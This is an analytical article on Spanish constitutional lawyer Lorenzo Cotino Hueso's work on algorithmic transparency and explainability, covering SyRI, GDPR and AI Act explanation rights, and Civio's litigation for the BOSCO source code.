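# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on algorithmic transparency and explainability as legal guarantees

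## Cotino, the 2022 book and transparency as a means of protecting rights

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia. He studies what governments and companies must disclose about the automated systems they use on people, such as programs that flag a household for a fraud check or work out who qualifies for a benefit. People who are never told that a program was involved can hardly object to how it worked. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic transparency. Cotino uses the term for any way of making information about an automated system available, in whatever form suits the purpose.

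Cotino's work on algorithms grew out of an earlier interest in open government. In 2003 Spain's national institute of public administration gave a special mention to his study of public transparency in Europe, according to the *Curriculum Vitae académico de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*. He was a substitute judge in the administrative division of Valencia's high court from 2000 to 2019. In December 2015 he joined the Valencian transparency council, which rules on disputes over access to public information, and in 2017 he became a full professor. On 19 February 2025 he told the justice committee of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), the lower house of the Spanish parliament, that he had produced more than a thousand judgments and at least five hundred council resolutions. He added that he was keen to leave the council, where the members' terms had expired about five years earlier.

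The committee was vetting him for the presidency of the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD. King Felipe VI appointed him six days later by *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). He still held the post on 5 August 2026, when he signed a resolution as president (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026). His main texts on the purposes of transparency date from 2022 and 2023. He wrote them as an academic, and they do not represent the agency's position.

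### The book

The central text is a chapter in *Transparencia y explicabilidad de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), a collective volume in three parts. Its editors, Cotino Hueso and Castellanos Claramunt, brought together nine authors, seven of them lawyers.

The first part deals with general questions and opens with Cotino's long chapter on concepts. Alfred Peris Manguillot, a mathematician, then asks whether algorithms can be made transparent and traceable, and explains why neural networks make that hard. Raquel Valle Escolano writes about the gender biases that automated systems can have and how these systems might be used to promote equality.

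Part two covers the public sector, with chapters by Gabriele Vestri and María Estrella Gutiérrez David on access to source code and one by Salvatore Palumbo on Italian law. The last part covers private life and work. Juan Manuel Belloto Gómez collects what Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica recommend to firms that want to explain their systems. Javier Plaza Penadés examines online contracts and "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users into unintended choices. Adrián Todolí Signes analyses the right of workers' representatives to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

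A department of the Valencian regional government helped pay for the book, which carries a notice that its content does not necessarily represent that government.

Jorge Castellanos Claramunt, also a constitutional lawyer at Valencia, co-edited the volume and co-signed its presentation but contributed no chapter. In *Sobre los desafíos constitucionales ante el avance de la inteligencia artificial*, Castellanos Claramunt (2023) argued that regulators must keep algorithms transparent, fair and open to public control, so that citizens can understand a decision and its effect on their rights, and that people need an effective way to contest it. He suggested that existing rights may need new content, such as a constitutional guarantee of transparency in the use of algorithms, and he took from Cotino the principle that the more harm a system can do, the more open it should be. A review in the AEPD's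 journal describes his later book, *DemocracIA. Un análisis en clave constitucional* (2025), as a study of democratic quality and of whether citizens can understand the rules that govern AI.

### Transparency for what?

Cotino's main claim in *Transparencia y explicabilidad de la inteligencia artificial y "compañía"* is that transparency is a means and has no fixed content. He had made the same argument about public administration twenty years earlier. He begins with the word "transparency", which economists, political scientists and lawyers each use differently. The word also sounds appealing, which tempts people to demand transparency without saying what they want it for. Cotino remarks that its real uses are often rather prosaic, such as a supplier telling a corporate customer how to run a product.

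Cotino takes from the Italian jurist Gregorio Arena the point that transparency is literally a property of physical bodies, like glass, and a metaphor when applied to an administration. People who use the metaphor are expressing an idea of how the administration ought to be, and that depends on the aim. The duties and rights that lawyers group under transparency therefore all serve a purpose, and what has to be disclosed changes with that purpose.

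Most of the purposes he lists concern the public and the people whom a system affects:

- Democratic control of the programmers, officials and junior analysts who "translate" a law into code, often without the legal or technical training to do it.
- Access to public information, which takes in programs and algorithms as well as the records that automated action leaves behind.
- Data protection, including the special duties of information attached to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on decisions that a machine takes alone.
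- Detection of errors, discrimination and bias, in public and private systems alike.
- Individual treatment, above all in policing, penalties and the courts, where an authority must weigh all the circumstances of the person in front of it.
- The ability to contest a decision and argue against it.

Bias detection and the power to contest are things that transparency could bring about, but access to information and data protection are bodies of law that already require disclosure and themselves need a purpose. The four items other than these two give usable tests. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the facts and rules that decided her case, whereas a researcher looking for discrimination needs results from thousands of cases and may not need the details of the applicant's.

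If transparency is a means of protecting rights, an authority can always reply that some other means, perhaps a human reviewer, already protects them. Cotino partly accepts this weakness, but he adds that the law can also make transparency an individual right, and in several places does, so that a person can demand it without first proving that it will achieve anything. He also draws on AI ethics. In 2018 the AI4People project, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, reduced 47 published principles to five. Four came from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just), and the fifth combined explainability with accountability. Cotino endorses the view that the fifth completes the others, since nobody can judge whether a system is harmful or unjust without knowing what it does. This argument still values transparency for its usefulness, as a condition for protecting people,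 and leaves open how much protection follows once that condition is met.

### Five terms and one refusal

Much of the chapter clarifies terminology, and an invented example helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose a town council uses a program to award rent support. An applicant gets 30 points for a low income, 10 for each child and 2 for each month on the waiting list, and needs 60 to qualify. A mother with a low income, one child and seven months on the list scores 54, so the council turns her down.

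Technical transparency is the degree to which a person can understand a model by inspecting its method, code, data and parameters. The council's program is highly transparent in this sense. Cotino, drawing on Gutiérrez David, mentions two components of technical transparency. A model is simulable if a human can redo the whole calculation in a reasonable time, as the mother can with a pencil. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself, as ten points for a child does. If the council replaced the formula with a large neural network trained on its past decisions, the program would lose both qualities, even if the council published every line of the code.

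Explainability is the capacity to state, in terms the recipient understands, how a system reached its result. Here the council could tell the applicant that they had 54 points and needed 60, and that three more months on the list would have been enough. Cotino follows Gutiérrez David in calling technical transparency passive, because an observer looks at the model and understands it, and explainability active, because it involves producing an account for a particular audience. Either can exist without much of the other. Engineers can partially explain an opaque network's output by changing the inputs one at a time and observing the effect, without seeing how the network works inside, while an applicant who cannot read the full formula learns little from being shown it.

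Interpretability is the least settled of the terms. Some writers treat it as a synonym of explainability. A 2022 draft from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguished explainability, which concerned the mechanism, from interpretability, which concerned the meaning of the output given the system's purpose. By that definition, an official interprets the 54 correctly if he takes it as a place in an order of priority and not as proof that the family can afford its rent. Cotino sets out the rival definitions without choosing between them, and concludes that transparency, explainability and interpretability are practically inseparable. His account reports the literature fairly, but it is less helpful to a judge who has to decide whether an authority has complied with a statute that uses one of the terms.

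Traceability means that someone has documented the data and steps behind a result so that others can follow them back. Suppose the mother had really waited eleven months, but a clerk typed the wrong date. Her score should have been 62, and a record of the inputs would reveal the mistake. Auditability means that an internal or independent examiner can assess a system's algorithms, data and design. An auditor might check whether points for waiting time disadvantage people who have just moved to the town. The examiner can do this in confidence, so a system can be auditable without the mother learning anything.

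### What the ethics documents agree on

To show how widely people accept the principle, Cotino cites two surveys of ethical guidelines for AI. In the first, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents in 2019 and found transparency in 73, more than any other value. Cotino takes the figure from a later book by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero and introduces it by saying that the principle appears in more than 84 documents, which cannot be right if the count was 73 of 84. The second survey, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard in 2020, found a principle of transparency and explainability in 94% of its documents.

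Fjeld's team also recorded what the documents put under that heading, and the breakdown is more informative than the total.

| Content under the heading | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 78% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Open-source data and algorithms | 28% |
| Notice that a person is dealing with an AI system | 25% |
| Notice that an AI system has decided about a person | 19% |
| Regular reporting | 17% |
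| A right to information | 11% |
| Open procurement by public bodies | 3% |

Support is broad for transparency in general terms but thin for nearly everything an affected person could insist on. Fewer than one in five documents call for people to be told when a system has made a decision about them, and without that notice people can hardly begin to contest the decision, which is the last of Cotino's purposes. Both surveys count declarations, so they show that companies, governments and campaigners like to endorse transparency, but they contain no evidence that it has protected anyone. Cotino Hueso (2023), in *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial pública*, repeated the two headline figures but dropped the breakdown.

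### SyRI

The court case over SyRI is a harder test of the thesis. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, would form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to run their files through it. The data could cover work, fines, taxes, property, housing and exclusion from benefits. SyRI linked the files and produced risk reports, each marking a person or company as worth investigating. The minister could keep a report for up to two years. People could ask whether the register held a report about them, but nobody was obliged to tell them separately after an investigation.

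Several civil society groups and two individuals, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state and won on 5 February 2020. According to The Hague District Court's summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the court relied on Article 8 of that convention, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the individual. The court accepted that preventing fraud serves economic welfare, but held that the legislation "in its current form" failed to strike this balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

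Cotino describes the case somewhat differently. In the 2022 chapter, he wrote that the court had found SyRI contrary to several fundamental rights, including equality and due process, essentially for lack of transparency. A year later, he added that the court might not have regarded those rights as affected if there had been more transparency.

The rights he names do not match the grounds given by The Hague District Court. The court focused on the alleged violation of Article 8, asking how serious the interference was, whether it was in accordance with the law and whether it was proportionate. Concerns about unequal treatment may have influenced that assessment, but the court's summary records no breach of equality or due process.

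Cotino's claim about the role of secrecy is better supported. The court treated the lack of transparency as a reason why the balance failed, and its words "in its current form" left the government room to try again with a better law. It is uncertain whether transparency alone would have saved this one. The court also asked for verifiability, which requires someone able to check the system as well as someone informed about it. Linking tax, housing and benefit records would still have been a serious intrusion, however much the ministry had published.

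Cotino cites SyRI to illustrate the idea that the law can relax other guarantees as transparency increases. The judgment does not go that far. The Dutch state had argued that the legislation contained enough safeguards, and it did include limits on storage and duties of confidentiality, but these were not enough to make up for the secrecy. That does not show that openness would have made up for missing safeguards, which the court could not decide because the system before it was not open.

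## Deciding what to explain, to whom and in how much detail

A mother whose benefit application fails, the official who runs the program and the auditor who checks it need different information about the same system. Cotino therefore first identifies who will receive the information and then asks how much they should get.

### Recipients and layers

Internal transparency is information for those who build, buy, use, audit or supervise a system. They need it to trace faults, operate the system properly and check that it works. External transparency, as Cotino uses the term, is information for the people a system affects and for the general public.

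He took the distinction from a 2021 guide by the Dutch interior ministry on the human rights impact of algorithms, but changed it. The ministry classed information for auditors, supervisors, judges and the people whose data an algorithm processes as internal, and only information for the general public as external. In his 2023 article, Cotino Hueso classed information for affected people as external, and shortly afterwards called the distinction useful and quoted the Dutch definition in full, without explaining the change.

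The choice matters because it affects how much detail the mother gets. The Dutch ministry grouped her with the judge and the auditor, who see detailed material. Cotino Hueso groups her with the general public, who usually get a plain summary, but he denies that external information has to be elementary. In the 2022 chapter he argued that it must often be about as technical as what a supervisory body receives, since affected people and campaign groups cannot otherwise exercise their rights.

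Because people differ in expertise, he proposes explaining in layers, as privacy notices do, with a short, simple text first and more detail for anyone who wants it. Applicants for a benefit might learn from the first layer that a program scores them, what it takes into account and whom to contact. The deepest layer would contain the weights, the threshold and the test results. The mother does not need to understand all this herself, as long as a lawyer or an expert acting for her can use it to challenge the refusal.

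In 2023 he added the idea of graded access, which ranges from information open to everyone to information that only public authorities can see, in a fixed place and under a duty of confidentiality. Between these extremes, the law could limit what readers may do with the material or make them liable for leaking it. Layers help readers who lack technical knowledge, while graded access helps an authority with a good reason for secrecy. If the authority reserves the most detailed layer for inspectors, the applicant gets only the summary and can no longer build the challenge that the layers were meant to support.

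### How much detail

Cotino takes three factors from the Dutch government's guidelines for public bodies: the algorithm's impact on the decision and the citizen, its autonomy from human control, and its type and complexity. Greater impact, autonomy or complexity calls for more transparency.

Cotino Hueso has worked out impact in most detail. In *Los usos de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, he ranked systems by impact, starting with those that pick people out for inspection or punishment. Next came systems that award contracts and subsidies, then those that allocate services such as health and education, and finally programs that answer the public's questions. The legal scholar Huergo had argued that choosing whom to inspect has almost no legal relevance. Cotino conceded that Spanish rules and case law seemed to support Huergo, but thought it was time to change them because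 a false alarm can do serious harm.

Two systems with the same error rate can also differ in impact. An error rate of one in a thousand is far worse when the errors keep people in prison than when they wrongly grant school subsidies. Scale matters too. At that rate, a program that handles 200,000 applications gets 200 wrong, and its mistakes may then enter the data used to train the next system. Cotino wants the law to tolerate less error in systems that public bodies use on a mass scale.

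Under the third factor, the more opaque a model is, the more transparency Cotino requires of it. This is awkward because owners of opaque models can disclose the least that people would understand. He therefore also asks for other measures, such as explanations, records and audits. He also cites a checklist from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which includes the question of whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. An agency that could award a benefit by adding up points would have to justify using a less interpretable model.

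These factors show whether a system calls for more or less explanation, but not how much. Cotino accepts that too much information can confuse readers and endanger privacy, security or intellectual property, and he does not say how to weigh the factors when they conflict. For example, a fully automatic points formula for a subsistence benefit has high impact and high autonomy but is very simple. The conflict causes no difficulty there because the formula is easy to publish. It is harder to say what he would require of a complex model that only advises an official.

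### Supervision in place of disclosure

For Cotino, human supervision can justify less disclosure. He gives the example of the Dutch guidelines, which allow a public body to describe its data analysis in general terms and withhold some details, for instance to protect investigations, as long as it compensates with sufficient internal and external supervision of those details.

Cotino treats two different safeguards as one. The factor of autonomy concerns a human who takes part in the decision about the mother, while the Dutch example concerns people who examine the parts of the system that the public cannot see. Neither can replace the other, because the official who signs her refusal may not understand the model, and the inspector may never see her file. His rule might therefore allow an authority to withhold details from her because someone signs each letter.

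The official's signature may be a formality. Someone who confirms 200 recommendations a day is formally in charge of each one but has little chance of noticing a bad one. Authorities also have a legal incentive to keep such an official. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an authority that can point to a human may avoid its special duties.

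Cotino called this danger a flight from the law. In *Los usos* he insisted on finding out what supervision really takes place. He relied on guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to intervene. The authority using the system should record the degree of intervention in its impact assessment. He also argued that the human oversight the AI Act requires for high-risk systems must not deprive people of their right to an explanation under data protection law.

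Cotino rejected the Italian jurist Galetta's view that a human must always take the decision. He thought that if a system has a sufficient legal and technical basis, humans need not review cases nobody has complained about. That is reasonable for a formula that applies a fixed rule. But because nobody has then looked at an applicant's own case, general checks on the system are no reason to tell her less about it.

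The objection therefore limits his rule but does not refute it. Supervision can replace disclosure only if the supervisor can see what the authority withholds from the public, can change the result and leaves a record of having checked. It is doubtful that authorities meet that standard. Lazcoz Moratinos (2026), in *Decisiones automatizadas en el Reglamento General de Protección de Datos*, concludes that the GDPR already requires meaningful and demonstrable human intervention, but that legislators urgently need to introduce reforms to make it effective.

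### A benefit that needs six points

Suppose an agency grants a benefit to families with at least 6 points. Each child counts for 2 points and a low income for 3. A low-income family with two children scores 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 and qualifies. With one child, it scores 2 + 3 = 5 and does not qualify. Anyone can recompute the result or dispute the rule, for example by asking why a high-income family with three children gets the benefit when a low-income family with one child does not.

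Now the agency replaces the formula with a neural network trained on past decisions. The network has in effect learned to take 2 points off any family that lives in a certain district or has moved house in the past year. Nobody wrote this rule or can read it in the network's millions of numbers. A low-income family with two children lives in the district and has just moved. It should have 7 points, but the network treats it as having 5 and rejects it.

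An official tries changing one input at a time but sees only the last column of this table, because the score is hidden inside the network.

| File given to the model | Hidden score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The family as it is | 5 | Refused |
| Another district | 5 | Refused |
| No recent move | 5 | Refused |
| Another district and no recent move | 7 | Granted |
| A third child | 7 | Granted |

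The test shows that a third child would have been enough for the family to qualify. But changing only the district or only the recent move has no effect, because the other still triggers the deduction, so the official would conclude that neither matters. The agency could then truthfully tell the family that it would have qualified with another child, without revealing the real reason for the refusal.

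Changing two details together exposes the deduction, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million possible files. The agency has the model, so it can run many of these tests, which the family can do only if someone gives it access. Even a complete set of tests would not show whether the district is a proxy for nationality or whether the deduction is lawful.

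Other techniques replace the opaque model with a simpler one that behaves similarly. If the network takes points off one family in ten, the old points formula, used as the simpler model, predicts its answer correctly for at least nine in ten, and an engineer might call that a good explanation. But the formula fails for families that lost the benefit because of the deduction, who are the most likely to complain. Some of the writers Cotino discusses say that a system is explainable only if the explanation matches what happens inside it. He reports this view without adopting it as a condition, but an applicant needs that match, because she may otherwise use her appeal to attack a reason that played no part in her case.

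### The logic of an automated decision

The GDPR contains the main individual right in this area. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects to tell people that it does so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Under Article 15, a person can ask for the same information later, including after a refusal. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, as it would for most public benefits, that law must provide the safeguards.

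Lawyers had long disagreed about what "meaningful information" means. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* summarises the ruling as requiring accessible, jargon-free information, so that the person understands which data the company used and how they influenced the result.

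A complex mathematical formula is not enough by itself. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. In the benefit example, the remark about a third child takes that form, but it would not satisfy the ruling on its own, because the family would still not know that the agency had used their district and recent move, or that these had counted against them.

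The same article reports, slightly too strongly, that companies cannot rely on trade secrets to refuse the information. Gualda (2026), who heads the legal studies office of the trade union confederation CCOO, explains in *Transparencia algorítmica y control democrático del poder tecnológico en la empresa* that secrecy does not automatically prevent disclosure but may limit what a person receives. A data protection authority or a court, not the company, has to weigh the interests. Until then, Gualda adds, the company should hand over at least a functional account of the system.

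The ruling supports Cotino's position on the first layer but only partly supports it on the deepest. He wants affected people to get technical information when they need it to defend their rights. The Court gives them a right to understand the decision, but disputed technical material may reach only the authority or the judge. A person who suspects the explanation is false then depends on that body to test it.

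Cotino now presides over the AEPD, an authority with this task. On 18 February 2026, it published guidance on agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the agency considers legal responsibility more complex to determine when an agent acts autonomously. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports the agency's view that knowing a system's input and output is not enough. That view concerns agents and is not a general standard for explaining refusals. The AEPD guide that Cotino cites on what to tell people about automated decisions dates from 2020, five years before he took office.

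### What workers' representatives can learn

Since 2021, Article 64.4.d of Spain's Workers' Statute has required companies to inform the works council of the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. The GDPR does not clearly give individuals the same right. Rodríguez Fernández (2025), in a presentation for the Fundación Carolina, takes the requirement to cover the variables, whether they include personal data, and the weight of each one in the decision. If an employer used the points formula to hand out family leave, the council could learn that a child counts for 2 and a low income for 3.

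The duty applies to algorithms that "affect" decisions, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a manager approve the result. The duty also supports Cotino's claim that external information can be technical, since the council represents the people the system affects and still receives the system's parameters.

The National High Court applied the right on 4 July 2025 in a case against Foundever Spain, a call-centre company. Bonnet Parejo (2025), in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, reports that the court required the company to inform workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and rest periods. Economist & Jurist's *La jurisprudencia española ahonda en la libertad sindical y la transparencia algorítmica* links the judgment to trade union freedom as well as transparency. The right thus protects collective bargaining, but an individual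 worker who wants to know why she was given a particular night shift still needs an explanation of her own case.

Gualda goes further, arguing that the representatives should have confidential access to the code or an equivalent when documents do not allow them to reconstruct how the system decides. He bases this on an analogy with the Supreme Court's ruling on BOSCO. This is a union lawyer's proposal, and the statute does not mention code. He also warns that informing workers does not make an unlawful system lawful or replace an impact assessment. This warning counts against Cotino's suggestion that the law may relax other guarantees as transparency increases.

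### The AI Act and Article 86

Cotino called the transparency in the draft AI Act mainly internal because most of the information was meant for the organisations using AI systems and for the authorities. Article 13 of the draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output. He noted that people often misunderstood this term, which meant the organisation running the system, such as a bank or a benefits agency, and not its customers or applicants. The system's maker had to keep detailed technical documentation for ten years, but this was for the authorities and generally confidential. The public got little more than notices about chatbots, emotion recognition and manipulated media, and a database with fairly basic information.

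The final Act removes the ambiguity by calling the organisation a deployer, and Article 13 is still written for deployers. The important addition is Article 86, which applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except for critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

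Article 86 partly addresses the problem of nominal supervision because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. An official's signature therefore does not remove the right to an explanation. Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, which would cover the neural network in the example. However, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

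The handwritten points formula probably falls outside the Act, because the legislators did not mean to cover programs that only execute rules written by people. Cotino had argued for covering all automated systems, since an error in a simple formula can also violate someone's rights. He had also called it inadmissible that the draft list of high-risk uses left out systems for pursuing tax fraud. Tax inspection is still not on the list, so a taxpayer selected by such a system cannot rely on Article 86.

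In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postpones the rules on classifying and operating Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, and the overview of the changes in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions no amendment to it.

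On its face, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed those rules but not her right. She may also not know that such a system was used, because deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to one has been postponed until December 2027.

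## Asking for the source code of a public algorithm

An explanation of one applicant's refusal cannot show whether the program treats everyone else as the law requires. To check that, campaigners and researchers in Spain have asked public bodies for source code, the program instructions that programmers write and read. They rely on the right of access to public information in Law 19/2013. They do not have to give a reason, but a good one can help when an authority or court weighs the request.

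### Whether code is public information

Article 13 of Law 19/2013 defines public information as contents or documents, in any format, that a public body holds and has produced or acquired in carrying out its functions. The ministry responsible for BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, argued that source code is neither content nor a document because it is a computer program. Cotino Hueso took the opposite view in December 2023, writing that information about public algorithms is in most cases public information, even though the law has no provision on algorithms and its planned reform did not include one. His reading fits the words "in any format" better. But María Estrella Gutiérrez David treated the legal nature of source code as disputed in the book that Cotino Hueso and Castellanos Claramunt edited.

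An authority can refuse to release public information if disclosure would harm one of twelve interests in Article 14, among them public security, intellectual property and the confidentiality of decision-making. The refusal must be justified and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether a stronger public or private interest favours access. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment on BOSCO, collects earlier rulings on these limits. Authorities must interpret the limits strictly and show harm in the specific case, so a general argument about a whole category of documents is not enough. If a limit affects only part of the information, Article 16 requires the authority to release the rest, unless what remains would be distorted or meaningless.

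Cotino considers these general rules insufficient for algorithms. He wants the law to regulate access to source code in some detail, or to require reasons for withholding it. He suggests that it could also specify who must prove a danger to security or intellectual property, and what technical reports they must provide. The graded access he proposes would depend partly on the rights at stake, and people would have a stronger claim to access where an algorithm affects matters such as health, education, employment or discrimination. Material disclosed in confidence might still become public later in court proceedings. He also thinks outsiders should sometimes be able to use the system itself and examine its results.

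Spain's Digital Rights Charter, which the government adopted in 2021, gives Cotino some support. The Charter provides for transparency about the data that a public AI system uses, its margin of error and whether it decides or only advises. It provides only that the law "may" regulate access to source code, especially to verify that a program does not produce discriminatory results. The Charter is not binding, so nobody can obtain code by invoking it.

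### What earlier requests obtained

Cotino Hueso collected several decisions in favour of access. He called the Catalan transparency authority a pioneer for its decision of 21 June 2017 on an algorithm used in managing public teaching staff. In 2021 the state transparency council supported access to the algorithm that the social security treasury uses to calculate pensions. In August 2023 the council ordered the interior ministry to provide the technical specification of VioGén or other documents showing how it works. VioGén is the police system for assessing the danger to victims of gender-based violence.

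He also had a good experience himself in 2020, when he put 17 questions to the Valencian government about SALER, an early-warning system set up under a 2018 regional law and initially called SATAN.

A team from the University of Valencia and Amnesty International had less success with the police. The Guardia Civil refused to provide information on biometric identification systems, citing a 1986 cabinet decision, extended in 1994, that classifies details of its units' staff and equipment as reserved. A request about ABIS, an automatic biometric identification system, failed under Article 14. The Mossos d'Esquadra, the Catalan police, also turned the team down.

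The VioGén decision concerned documents that describe the system. In 2019 the council had used almost the same wording when it gave applicants the documentation on BOSCO but refused the code. Such documents are useful, but a reader has to trust that the program does what they describe. The refusals over biometric systems raise a different problem. If an old secrecy classification is enough to justify a refusal, the authority never has to weigh the interests in the particular case, and graded access can help only if the classification allows it.

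### How BOSCO decides

BOSCO checks applications for the *bono social*, the discount for vulnerable households. According to the ecological transition ministry's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the discount is 35%, or 50% for severely vulnerable consumers, with temporary rates of 42.5% and 57.5% until 31 December 2026. A household can qualify if its income is below a threshold that depends on its size and on circumstances such as disability. Large families qualify whatever their income, as do retirement and incapacity pensioners who receive the minimum pension.

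The applicant sends her papers to an electricity supplier, which enters her details in BOSCO, a program connected to tax and social security data. Within five working days the supplier sees whether she meets the requirements, does not meet them or cannot be checked, and then informs her.

Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public bodies, began looking into the program after rejected applicants contacted it. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries had the discount, although the government had expected 2.5 million. These figures do not measure errors in the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* counts more than half a million rejections, but notes that other people may have found the paperwork daunting or never heard of the discount.

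Civio also told the Supreme Court that BOSCO had denied the discount to widows and required large families to give consent when the rules did not. Civio had found these errors without seeing the code, and wanted to see it to check for others.

### Seven years of refusals

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, the source code then in use and any other documents showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply in time, so Civio complained to the state transparency council. The ministry argued there that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that somebody could use the code to copy the program.

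The council granted part of the request on 18 February 2019. It rejected the security objection because the ministry had hardly argued it, and ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. The ministry then handed over one document describing what the program does and how, and another listing typical applicants with the result BOSCO should give for each.

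Civio sued for the code and lost twice, before a central administrative court on 30 December 2021 and before the National High Court on 30 April 2024. The first court held that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure. It reasoned that an official body took the decision, and that an applicant could challenge it by showing that she met the legal requirements. But a widow who trusts a wrong refusal has no reason to appeal. Civio objected that the rules gave officials no part in the assessment.

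The court also said that when BOSCO could not complete a check, the applicant would be asked for documents, not refused. But the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires the supplier to reject the application in that situation and give the reason. The discrepancy shows that an official description of a procedure may be unreliable.

On security, both courts relied on a report by the head of the technical unit that manages BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for flaws that even its makers didn't know about and use them to reach data on income, disability or gender-based violence. The National Cryptologic Centre agreed that disclosure makes vulnerabilities more severe. The National High Court held that Civio had not disproved the danger and could have offered expert evidence. Civio would have had to produce that evidence without seeing the code, while the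 state's main witness ran the disputed system. Cotino's proposal to settle the burden of proof by law addresses this problem.

The intellectual property argument was weaker, because a public body can own the copyright in its software without being harmed when someone reads it. Civio pointed out that copyright covers most of what an administration writes, apart from laws and formal decisions, so interpreting this limit broadly would leave few documents subject to the right of access.

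### The judgment of September 2025

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. By then the transparency council had withdrawn from the case, leaving the state's lawyers to defend the refusal. Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision if the court would not grant all of it, but the court recognised a right to the application's source code so that Civio could check it against the rules.

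According to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), the judges gave great weight to Civio's purpose, which was to find out whether a public program wrongly denied help to people at risk of energy poverty. They did not think the mere possibility of harm to the administration's intellectual property outweighed this.

The judges also noted that the code contains no personal data about applicants. That does not fully answer the security report, whose author feared that the code would help attackers reach data stored elsewhere. The judges' better answer was that disclosure gives the administration a reason to build in precautions and lets independent readers find vulnerabilities that its own staff have missed. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers depends on how quickly the ministry fixes the vulnerabilities that others find.

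The FSFE, which campaigns for public bodies to release their software freely, calls the freedom to study code constitutionally necessary. The court was more cautious, holding that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so other authorities can still argue that a description is enough in their case. A ministry that wants to refuse access must now justify the refusal, which is harder when its program decides on social rights.

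Italian judges had reached a similar result eight years earlier. Salvatore Palumbo's chapter in the 2022 book examines the "Buona Scuola" case, named after a school reform under which the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code, although the ministry had already supplied a description. Other countries differ on whether to release source code. The FSFE reports that a 2016 French law treats it as a government document to be released in certain circumstances, but that French courts have still blocked access. In the Netherlands a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

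### Waiting for the code

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. It therefore could not yet check BOSCO's code for further errors.

Delay of this kind is common. Civio counted 324 unheeded transparency rulings at central government level and 942 at regional and local level between 2015 and March 2025. A statute on access to code, such as the one Cotino proposes, would need deadlines and penalties as well as criteria, because otherwise an authority could lose the case and still withhold the code.

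### Graded access or publication for everyone

Cotino described graded access in 2023, while Civio's appeal was still before the National High Court. His account therefore predates Civio's defeat in 2024 and its victory in 2025.

Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer at Valencia who has often worked with Cotino, starts from a different premise. In 2020 he argued that programs which determine administrative decisions function as regulations, and that public bodies must give them the same guarantees, including publication. Nobody would then have to request the code or persuade a court that their purpose in seeking it was important. Intellectual property would mostly stop being an issue, since Spanish copyright law does not protect legal provisions.

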